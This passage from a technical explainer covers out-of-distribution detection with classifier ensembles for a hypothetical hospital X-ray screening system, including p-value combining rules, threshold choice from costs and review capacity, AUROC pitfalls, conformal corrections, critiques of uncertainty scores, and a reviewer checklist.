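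*Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) uses p-values to combine scores from different models. Suppose five members give p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.60 for one X-ray. The table shows four ways to combine them into one p-value.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined p-value | Needs independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member (Bonferroni) | 5 × lowest | 0.050 | No |
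| Majority (Rüger) | 5/3 × third lowest | 0.067 | No |
| All members | Highest | 0.600 | No |
| Fisher | Sum of logarithms | 0.003 | Yes |

The first three rows use one formula, K/k times the k-th lowest p-value, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) lists as valid under any dependence. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) points out that, for large ensembles, the majority version is roughly twice the median p-value. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses other averages that don't require independence, but its p-values come from different layers of one language model.

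Fisher's method can give a combined p-value that is far too small when the members are similar. If five members always give the same p-value, that value is 0.05 or less on one familiar X-ray in 20. For five values of 0.05, however, Fisher's formula returns 0.0009 because it assumes the values are independent. Its sum of logarithms can still be a useful score, but the hospital must then set the threshold from calibration data instead of the formula.

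### Summing the votes of novelty classifiers

*Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels* (Vinokurov and Weinshall, 2016) describes an older scheme that trains classifiers to recognise novelty. It repeatedly sets aside about 10% of the known classes as "presumed novel" and trains a network on the rest. For each split, a binary classifier learns to separate the two groups by how the ratio of the network's highest to second-highest confidence compares with the usual ratio for the predicted class. The final score is the number of binary classifiers that vote "novel".

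The analysis places the threshold midway between the expected vote counts for known and novel inputs. Suppose there are 40 classifiers, each of which flags 70% of novel inputs and 30% of inputs from classes it treats as known. A novel input gets 28 votes on average. About 4 of the 40 classifiers treat any given known class as novel, so an input from that class gets 36 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 13.6 votes on average, which puts the threshold at 20.8.

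With enough classifiers, the probability of error approaches zero, because the gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of votes, while their random spread grows only with its square root. This assumes that the votes are independent given whether the input is known or novel, as Vinokurov and Weinshall state in a footnote. That assumption is unlikely to hold because the classifiers learn from heavily overlapping data. The midpoint also depends on how real novel inputs behave, which the hospital can only estimate from the classes it sets aside. It doesn't target a particular false alarm rate.

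The experiments varied the threshold instead of testing the midpoint. For single images, the AUROC was 0.68 on both CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. The confidence ratio alone scored 0.65 and 0.62. At the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate, both rates were 38%. Results declined only slowly as the number of classifiers fell to five, which suggests that the extra votes added little independent evidence. If the classifiers voted independently, each flagging 60% of novel inputs and 40% of known ones, going from 5 votes to 40 would cut the error rate from 32% to about 10%.

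### A multiple-testing rule

Magesh and colleagues treat each score as a separate test of whether the input is familiar. Their method doesn't require independence:

1. Compute K scores for the new input, with higher values more suspicious.
2. Convert each score to a conformal p-value using a shared calibration set.
3. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
4. Compare the i-th lowest with the limit a × i/(K × C), where a is the target false alarm rate.
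5. Flag the input if any p-value is at or below its limit.

The constant C is (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). For five scores, the sum in the second bracket is 2.28. If ε is 1 and the target is 5%, the limits rise from 0.0022 for the lowest p-value to 0.0109 for the highest. They rise because several fairly low p-values together can be as strong evidence as one very low one.

The sum corrects for dependence. Without ε, the limits are L, 2L, 3L and so on. A familiar input's p-value falls between (j − 1)L and jL with probability L. If a p-value in that band contributes to a false alarm, at least j p-values must contribute, so it accounts for at most 1/j of the alarm. Adding L/j over all bands and all K scores shows that the probability of a false alarm is at most K × L × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). Dividing the limits by the sum in brackets brings this bound back to a.

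The factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. As with the stricter rank in the previous section, the guarantee is conditional on the hospital's own calibration set and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller ε makes the detector more sensitive but requires more calibration data. With five scores, a 5% target, ε = 1 and δ = 0.10, the paper's condition requires about 5,000 calibration inputs.

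The experiments combined 11 scores from a ResNet34, or 9 from a DenseNet. The scores were based on distances from class averages and unusual feature correlations in individual layers, plus energy. All the scores for a given input came from one network, so they weren't the outputs of ensemble members.

With CIFAR-10 as the known data and a false alarm rate of 10%, the ResNet34 combination detected 97.0% to 98.0% of images from four OOD sets. Energy alone detected 73.2% to 81.2%. A majority vote over the same 11 scores detected 81.1% to 91.3%, though the paper doesn't specify whether the 10% rate applied to each score or to the vote. The vote may have done worse because different layers detected different kinds of images, so often only a minority of scores were high. Ensemble members with the same design and training data might not complement one another as well as these layers did.

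A simpler rule that compares only the lowest p-value with a fixed limit trailed the full method by at most 3.5 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN tests. The gains were less consistent when CIFAR-100 was the known data, where the DenseNet combination detected 70.8% of house numbers while feature correlations alone detected 77.9%.

### Calibrating the combined score directly

Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, avoid the correction for dependence by calibrating after combining. They convert each score into a value that follows a standard normal distribution on familiar inputs. If u is that value, with its sign chosen so that higher means more suspicious, the score adds

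- u²/2 to the total if u is at least 0.25, and
- 0.25u − 0.03 otherwise.

A score with u = 3 adds 4.5, while one with u = −3 subtracts only 0.78. A low score therefore can't cancel a high one the way it would in a plain average, but several moderately high scores still add up.

The formula comes from a model in which the scores are independent, but the false alarm guarantee doesn't depend on that model. The threshold for the total comes from a separate validation set, using the stricter rank from the previous section, so it already reflects any dependence between the scores. If the scores are dependent, though, the formula may detect fewer novel inputs than a better one would.

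The comparison used 24 scores from several differently trained networks, each applied to four rotations of an image. These scores didn't come from interchangeable ensemble members either. The table below gives average detection rates. In the last column, each CIFAR-10 class served in turn as the novel class.

| Combining rule | CIFAR-10 known, 5% false alarms | SVHN known, 5% false alarms | One class left out, 25% false alarms |
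|---|---|---|---|
| Reehorst and Schniter | 86.2% | 97.8% | 75.2% |
| Fisher | 86.2% | 97.8% | 73.3% |
| Sum of normal values (Stouffer) | 86.3% | 97.6% | 73.7% |
| Lowest p-value (Bonferroni) | 79.2% | 94.9% | 73.3% |

These figures use thresholds set on the familiar test images rather than by the guaranteed procedure, which would usually be stricter. Rules that add up evidence from all the scores did clearly better when the novel images came from another data set. For the left-out classes, which are closer to the hospital's problem, the choice of rule mattered less than the choice of scores. Using only the four best-suited scores raised detection from 75.2% to 80.3%, because the other 20 were mostly weaker.

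### Requiring every detector to pass an input

Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, flags an input if any of three detectors flags it. The inputs are suggested changes to a person's record that would reverse an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. A search can find such changes in odd regions of the data where the classifier's output is unreliable, so the detectors reject implausible records.

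The detectors are an isolation forest and two methods based on nearby training records, so the combined scores again don't come from members of a classifier ensemble. Each detector has a target false alarm rate of 5%, but Ali gives no guarantee for the three together. If each met its target, the share of normal records flagged by at least one would be at most 15%, or 14.3% if the errors were independent. The detectors flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4% of real records from the Adult census data, so the share flagged by at least one must have been between 7.1% and 17.9%.

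Requiring suggestions to pass all three detectors lowered the share of people for whom the search found a usable suggestion from 59.7% to 54.2% on the census data, and from 92.4% to 31.8% on the credit records. The isolation forest alone lowered the credit figure to 33.8%, so this one strict detector caused nearly all of that loss. A detector that took no part in the search flagged 0.8% of the remaining credit suggestions, down from 16.4% without the requirement. But among people for whom the search succeeded both with and without the requirement, the drop was only 3.5 percentage points, so most of the apparent improvement in plausibility came from losing difficult cases.

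### When to use each approach

For pairwise disagreement, the hospital has to combine the members' outputs into one score and apply one threshold to it. Combining first is also the better starting point for single-model scores when the members have the same design and training data, because their scores have similar scales and averaging keeps differences that a vote discards. Xia and Bouganis got their best overall results by averaging the members' energy scores. If the scales differ, the hospital should convert the scores to p-values or normal values before averaging.

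A majority vote is useful when one member may be faulty, because a single extreme score can't decide the outcome. Requiring every member to flag an input makes sense only if false alarms would do serious harm, since one member that fails to flag a new disease prevents the alarm.

Flagging an input when any score crosses its limit works well with a few scores that detect different kinds of novelty. The hospital could compute one p-value from average pairwise total variation, which detects conflicts like R, and another from average entropy, which detects shared doubt like Q. If it flags an X-ray when either p-value is 0.025 or less, the false alarm rate is at most 5% on average over calibration sets, regardless of how the two scores depend on each other. Alternatively, with a second calibration set, the hospital can apply the rank rule to the lower of the two p-values, which may allow a looser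 limit if the scores often raise false alarms on the same X-rays.

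## Judging the detector at the threshold in use

Once the hospital has set its threshold t, only the detection rate and the false alarm rate at t affect its patients and experts. Most published comparisons instead rank detectors by AUROC, which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds.

### What AUROC averages over

The AUROC is the detection rate averaged evenly over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. If the hospital can't accept a false alarm rate above 5%, then 95% of that range comes from thresholds it would never use.

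Suppose detector A catches 60% of novel inputs at a false alarm rate of 5% and improves slowly after that. Detector B catches 30% at that rate, but 95% at a false alarm rate of 30%. Joining these points with straight lines gives A an AUROC of 0.775 and B an AUROC of 0.846, although A catches twice as many novel inputs at the false alarm rate the hospital can accept. A partial AUROC, which averages the detection rate over false alarm rates from 0% to 5%, is 0.30 for A and 0.15 for B.

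Published tables contain reversals of this kind, though many are small. For ordinary ensembles with SVHN as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, Țifrea and colleagues report a higher AUROC for the entropy of the average than for pairwise disagreement (0.97 against 0.96). But at 95% detection, disagreement leaves more ID inputs unflagged (89% against 88%). In the ImageNet experiments of Xia and Bouganis, the entropy of the average has a slightly higher mean AUROC than average entropy (0.882 against 0.881), but also a higher, and so worse, false positive rate at 95% TPR (58.0% against 57.5%). Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

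Some of the individual OOD sets in the ImageNet experiments show larger effects. On Openimage-O, a set of everyday photographs, average energy and average entropy have nearly the same AUROC (0.8830 and 0.8829), but their false positive rates are 57% and 67%. On ImageNet-O, single networks scored by energy have a lower AUROC than the five-member ensemble scored by the entropy of the average (0.771 against 0.792), but their false positive rate is three percentage points lower.

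A figure reported at 95% detection describes the detector at a single threshold, but probably not the one the hospital uses. Finding the threshold that gives 95% detection requires labelled novel inputs, whereas the hospital sets its threshold t from familiar ones. A more useful figure is the detection rate on a stand-in disease, with t set to give the intended false alarm rate.

### From rates to workload

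On split CIFAR-10, ERD with three members wrongly flags 43% of ID inputs when it catches 95% of novel ones. If a detector with these rates screened 10,000 X-rays, of which 1% showed a new disease, it would flag 95 of the 100 novel X-rays and 4,257 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

At the hospital's rate of 500 X-rays a week, this would take 20 weeks, and the experts would receive about 218 X-rays a week, fewer than five of them novel. An ensemble of five members instead of three would do slightly better. It leaves 66% of ID inputs unflagged, so it would raise 3,366 false alarms, and nearly 3% of its flags would be correct.

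A stricter threshold changes the workload much more. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 60%, the detector would raise 60 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 11% of the flags would be correct. It would miss 40 patients instead of 5.

The odds that a flagged input is novel equal the odds before flagging multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate. This ratio is 0.95/0.43, or 2.2, at the looser setting and 0.60/0.05, or 12, at the stricter one. If 1% of inputs are novel, the odds before flagging are 1 to 99. The table shows the share of flags that are correct for other proportions of novel inputs.

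| Novel inputs | 95% detection, 43% false alarms | 60% detection, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 19.7% | 57.1% |
| 50% | 68.8% | 92.3% |

The last row matches the benchmark, where half the test inputs were novel. There, more than two-thirds of ERD's flags would be correct. With the same two rates, the detector is far less useful when novel inputs are rare.

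The real result could be worse than calculated, because ERD's fine-tuning batch was also half novel. Țifrea and colleagues report good performance over a broad range of proportions but warn that ERD isn't designed for very rare outliers. With 1% novel inputs, a weekly batch of 500 X-rays would contain only about five showing the new disease for the members to learn to disagree about.

### Choosing t from costs

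If the hospital can put a price on its errors, it can choose the t with the lowest expected cost. Let w be the share of novel inputs. The expected cost per input is

w × (1 − detection rate) × cost of a miss + (1 − w) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

The cost of a miss here means the harm of missing a novel case minus what its expert review would have cost. Lowering t is worthwhile as long as the gain in detection rate, divided by the rise in false alarm rate, is more than

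((1 − w) / w) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose the detector has four possible thresholds. The loosest has ERD's rates, and the rates for the others are invented. The table gives the total harm for 10,000 X-rays, in units of one false alarm.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | w = 1%, a miss costs 100 | w = 1%, a miss costs 30 | w = 0.1%, a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
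| 0% (flag nothing) | 0% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 30% | 7,099 | 2,199 | **800** |
| 5% | 60% | 4,495 | **1,695** | 900 |
| 15% | 80% | **3,485** | 2,085 | 1,699 |
| 43% | 95% | 4,757 | 4,407 | 4,346 |

If 1% of inputs are novel and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the formula gives 0.99, so each added point of false alarms must bring at least 0.99 points of detection. Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 15% is worthwhile because it adds 20 points of detection, or 2 per point of false alarms. Raising it further to 43% adds only 15 points of detection for 28 points of false alarms, which is too little. If novel inputs are ten times rarer, the best false alarm rate falls from 15% to 1%, and the setting that detects 95% of them does over four times as much harm as having no detector.

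Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an input is under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution. This holds whether the user limits one error rate or weighs the harm from both kinds of error. Only the threshold differs, and in the second case the formula above gives it. Disagreement isn't a likelihood ratio, so the hospital has to estimate both error rates at each t, using stand-in diseases for the detection rate.

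The hardest numbers to supply are w and the harm from a miss. In an outbreak, the hospital may not need to catch every patient, because a few confirmed cases are enough to alert the experts. If ten patients have the new disease and the detector catches each with probability 0.30, independently of the others, the chance of missing all ten is under 3%. However, patients with the same disease may have similar scores, so a detector that misses one may miss them all.

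### Choosing t from reviewing capacity

Experts can often examine only a fixed number of X-rays. If they have time for 10 of the 500 that arrive each week, the hospital can rank the week's X-rays by score and send them the top 10. The threshold is then the tenth-highest score or just below it, and nobody needs to estimate costs.

The hospital has capacity for 200 flagged X-rays in every 10,000. If 1% of the 10,000 are novel, the threshold with a 1% false alarm rate flags 129 X-rays, and the threshold with a 5% rate flags 555. Interpolation between the two gives about 35 novel X-rays and 165 familiar ones among the 200 highest-scoring X-rays. For this hospital, the most relevant comparison between two detectors is how many novel X-rays each would place in its top 200.

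A fixed review capacity also makes the detection rate fall when novel inputs become common. If 10% of the X-rays were novel, the same interpolation gives about 154 novel X-rays in the top 200. The experts would see more than four times as many novel cases, but the detection rate would drop from 35% to 15%. The hospital should therefore add reviewers when an unusually large share of the flagged X-rays turns out to be novel.

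Ranking works for a weekly search, but a system that decides as each patient arrives needs a fixed threshold t. If t is set on calibration data to give a false alarm rate of 2%, the system flags about ten patients in a week without novel diseases, though the number varies from week to week.

### Intervals for test samples and training runs

A measured detection rate depends on which inputs are in the test set. If the detector catches 60 of 100 stand-in X-rays at a fixed t, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(0.60 × 0.40/100), or 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. With 1,000 X-rays and the same rate, the interval would be about 57% to 63%.

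The bootstrap is an easy way to get a confidence interval for AUROC or for the false positive rate at 95% TPR. It draws many new test sets from the original with replacement, sampling ID and OOD inputs separately, and recalculates the metric on each one. If the metric depends on a threshold chosen from the test data, the threshold is chosen again for each new test set. When some patients have several X-rays, the bootstrap should draw patients instead of single images.

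Retraining the whole ensemble with new seeds adds another source of variation. Suppose five training runs give detection rates of 52%, 58%, 60%, 63% and 67%, each measured on the same 1,000 X-rays. The mean is 60% and the standard deviation is 5.6 points, far more than the 1.5 points expected from the test sample. A 95% interval for the mean over training runs is about 53% to 67%, more than twice as wide as the interval based only on the test sample.

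This second interval matters when comparing training methods, which requires repeated runs. A hospital using ERD also needs repeated runs because it gets a new ensemble every week. A hospital that has finished training and will keep the same ensemble for a year can judge that ensemble by its results on new test inputs.

Published results often give too little information to judge small differences. Xia and Bouganis report the spread for single networks but trained only one ensemble. The false positive rate for energy averaged 38% ± 23 points (two standard deviations) on images of random noise, while the spread on the near OOD images was only ± 2 points. Țifrea and colleagues say only that the variance over repeated ERD runs was below 0.01, which allows a standard deviation of up to 0.10, ten times the AUROC difference in the SVHN reversal.

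Over three runs with SVHN as the OOD data, Hofman and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.872 for mutual information and 0.868 for variance, each with a standard deviation of 0.005. With so few runs, a 95% interval for either mean extends about 0.012 in each direction, so the two intervals overlap. One measure could still be better, because both scores come from the same ensembles and may rise and fall together. Subtracting one AUROC from the other within each run, and reporting the mean and spread of those differences, gives a more sensitive comparison.

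### Keeping near and far OOD apart

A pooled result depends on the share of easy inputs in the test set. A detector that catches 95% of misplaced holiday photographs and 40% of new pneumonias detects 67.5% of an equal mixture of the two, and 90% of a mixture that is ten-elevenths photographs. The hospital cannot work out from either pooled figure how many pneumonia patients it would miss.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) reports near and far results separately for 18 single-network detectors. The table shows three. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest training examples in the network's internal features, and ViM combines features with raw scores. Each cell gives the ordinary AUROC, then a corrected value that the next part explains.

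| Known inputs | Score | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Top probability | 0.877 / 0.866 | 0.910 / 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour | 0.907 / 0.897 | 0.931 / 0.922 |
| CIFAR-100 | Top probability | 0.804 / 0.789 | 0.776 / 0.760 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViM | 0.748 / 0.732 | 0.821 / 0.807 |

With CIFAR-100 as the known data, top probability detects near OOD inputs better than ViM does but far ones worse, so an average over both would hide the result that matters to the hospital. Methods often rank similarly on near and far inputs, though. Paplhám and colleagues ranked uncertainty methods by how well they detected each kind. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.92 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and 0.74 with photographs of faces.

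### Conformal corrections to benchmark metrics

Benchmarks estimate false alarm rates from a limited number of ID test inputs, so a lucky sample can make a detector look better than it is. To correct for this, Novello and colleagues replace the estimated rate at each threshold with an upper bound, using a method from Bates and colleagues. They then redraw the ROC curve and calculate the area under it. With 99% confidence, the true false alarm rate is no higher than the bound at any threshold.

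The correction typically lowers AUROC by one to two percentage points. It is similar for all the detectors on a given benchmark, so their order hardly changes. Novello and colleagues note that leading methods often differ by only a fraction of a point. This is a reason to report intervals for the differences, though some of these leads may still be meaningful because the methods share the same test inputs. On a second collection of benchmarks, where many test sets were much smaller, the corrections were larger and varied more.

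One simple version of the correction, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart bound, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to every false alarm rate, where n is the number of ID test inputs and δ is the allowed failure probability. For 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, this is 1.5 percentage points. The correction shifts the whole ROC curve to the right by that amount and lowers the AUROC by about as much. The relative effect is larger at the hospital's threshold, where a false alarm rate of 5% becomes 6.5%, or 30% more false alarms. The Monte Carlo version that Novello and colleagues use for their main results gives tighter bounds.

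A corrected AUROC is a cautious estimate but not necessarily a more accurate one, because the correction accounts only for chance variation in the ID test inputs. It does not account for a small OOD test set, differences between training runs, or a real disease that is harder to detect than the stand-in.

### Does label uncertainty answer the right question?

All these figures measure how well a score happens to separate two groups of inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores aren't suited to the task. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to give an input, not whether the input comes from another distribution. Training only on known classes doesn't require a classifier to learn the features that would distinguish inputs from another distribution. A network trained to separate cars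 from trucks may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence if some of the dog's features resemble those it uses to recognise trucks.

One kind of error is flagging a familiar input as novel because its label is uncertain, which can happen with input Q if it is a blurred X-ray of a known condition. Li and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs for which human annotators had identified more than one correct label. Uncertainty scores distinguished these familiar photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

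The other kind of error is giving a novel input a confident label, as happens with input P if it is a new disease. All the uncertainty scores performed about as badly as guessing on one OOD class, images of striped textures. Across 14 image networks, with thresholds that passed 95% of familiar inputs, the scores missed more than 60% of OOD inputs on average. The false alarm rate was therefore 5%, as in the workload example, but the average detection rate was below 40%.

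The same problem appeared in a language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but at the same threshold its uncertainty scores missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One, SNLI, uses the same task and the same three labels, so missing its examples may do little harm if the model still classifies them correctly. The other is built from questions and the three labels fit it poorly, so misses there matter more.

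Li and colleagues extend the objection to ensembles. They argue that disagreement reflects doubt about which model is right, and that this doubt disappears with unlimited familiar data, so the score falls to zero everywhere, even on OOD inputs. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer instead of a deep ensemble. They trained a linear layer on fixed features from a pretrained network to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the range of plausible weights with a bell-shaped distribution. As the training set grew, this distribution narrowed and OOD detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single network.

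A linear layer is a favourable case for the argument, because enough data determines its few weights and therefore its output on every input. Large networks trained from random weights can all fit the familiar data and still differ on other inputs, so their disagreement there need not vanish. The experiment is more relevant to ensembles whose members share a frozen pretrained network.

Most of the objection holds for ordinary ensembles. Disagreement is indirect evidence of novelty, and the ImageNet results of Xia and Bouganis show that it can be weak evidence. The hospital can still use disagreement if tests at its own threshold show that this finds enough patients, but it can't assume that disagreement will work just because the members are uncertain.

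ERD comes much closer to what Li and colleagues want a detector to determine, because its fine-tuning batch contains novel inputs. Disagreement therefore depends partly on whether an input resembles the training set or only the batch.

The binary classifier from the ERD experiments is trained directly to tell whether an input is novel, yet it did worse than ERD on all three near OOD pairs. With limited data, this direct training can work less well than inferring novelty from disagreement about labels.

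Li and colleagues also tested adding an "anything else" class as a remedy. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then classified bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. ERD avoids part of this problem because its novel examples come from the hospital's own patients, but it could still miss a second new disease.

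Training on outliers can also damage the classifier. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain on a set of outliers, its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than ten percentage points. This matters less for ERD in the hospital, because a separate system makes the diagnoses.

### Is OOD detection a test of epistemic uncertainty?

Researchers often use OOD detection to judge measures of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a model's limited knowledge rather than from noise in the labels. Paplhám and colleagues tested whether this is sound. They define the target for these measures as regret, the extra loss on an input compared with the best possible predictor. If experts divide evenly between two diagnoses for an X-ray, a model that gives each a probability of one half has zero regret, even though its prediction is uncertain.

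Calculating regret requires the true probability of each label, which ordinary datasets don't provide. The study therefore used datasets of images that many people had labelled, including CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. It ranked 14 uncertainty methods on three tasks: identifying inputs with high regret, detecting OOD inputs, and choosing examples to label in active learning.

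| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | Eight specialised image sets (median) | Ages of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and near / far OOD detection | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Near / far OOD detection and active learning | 0.34 / 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.21 / 0.31 |

The medians leave out three of the eight image sets, where the regret rankings were unstable. On CIFAR-10H, the regret rankings from two seeds had a correlation of 0.93, so random variation in training doesn't explain the low figures. The small number of methods is a bigger limitation, because with only 14, a correlation must exceed about 0.54 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation of 0.18 is therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. The results also depend on the loss used. The CIFAR-10H figures above use log loss, while Brier and zero-one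 loss gave correlations between regret and OOD detection of 0.22 to 0.53.

Theory also predicts that the rankings will differ, because the ideal OOD score, the likelihood ratio, depends only on how common an input is in each distribution, while regret depends on whether the model's prediction is wrong. An X-ray from a new scanner may be OOD and still get the best possible diagnosis, and an unusual case of tuberculosis may be ID and get a bad one.

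A method that does well at OOD detection may therefore be poor at finding the familiar patients whose diagnoses need checking. A proof that a score estimates epistemic uncertainty also gives little reason to expect the score to detect new diseases. Regret can't replace detection tests for a new disease, because the correct diagnosis isn't among the model's labels. Hofman and colleagues similarly regard the success of mutual information as specific to the kinds of shift they tested, and cite Li and colleagues as a reason for caution.

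### A checklist for reviewing a detector

1. Write down which inputs the detector should flag. A new disease belongs on the list, but a new scanner may not if the classifier still works on its images.
2. Find out whether any OOD test inputs influenced the training, the choice of score or the threshold. With ERD, make sure that no test patient was in the fine-tuning batch.
3. Ask for the detection rate and false alarm rate at the t in use, and check which class the report counts as positive.
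4. Turn both rates into weekly counts of correct flags, false alarms and missed patients. Repeat the calculation with novel inputs ten times rarer than expected.
5. Compare the number of flags with the time experts have available, or calculate the expected cost at several thresholds.
6. Run a single network with entropy and with energy at the same false alarm rate. The ensemble should find enough additional novel inputs to justify its cost.
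7. Look at the results for the hardest stand-in disease separately, and ignore any average that includes obviously irrelevant images.
8. Ask for intervals that reflect the number of test patients. If the hospital will retrain the ensemble regularly, ask for results from several complete training runs as well.
9. Examine some of the familiar inputs that the detector flagged and the novel ones that it missed. Many blurred but familiar images among the flags, or confident and unanimous predictions among the misses, are signs that the score is measuring doubt about labels instead of novelty.
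10. Confirm that the threshold came from the current version of the ensemble and from recent patients.
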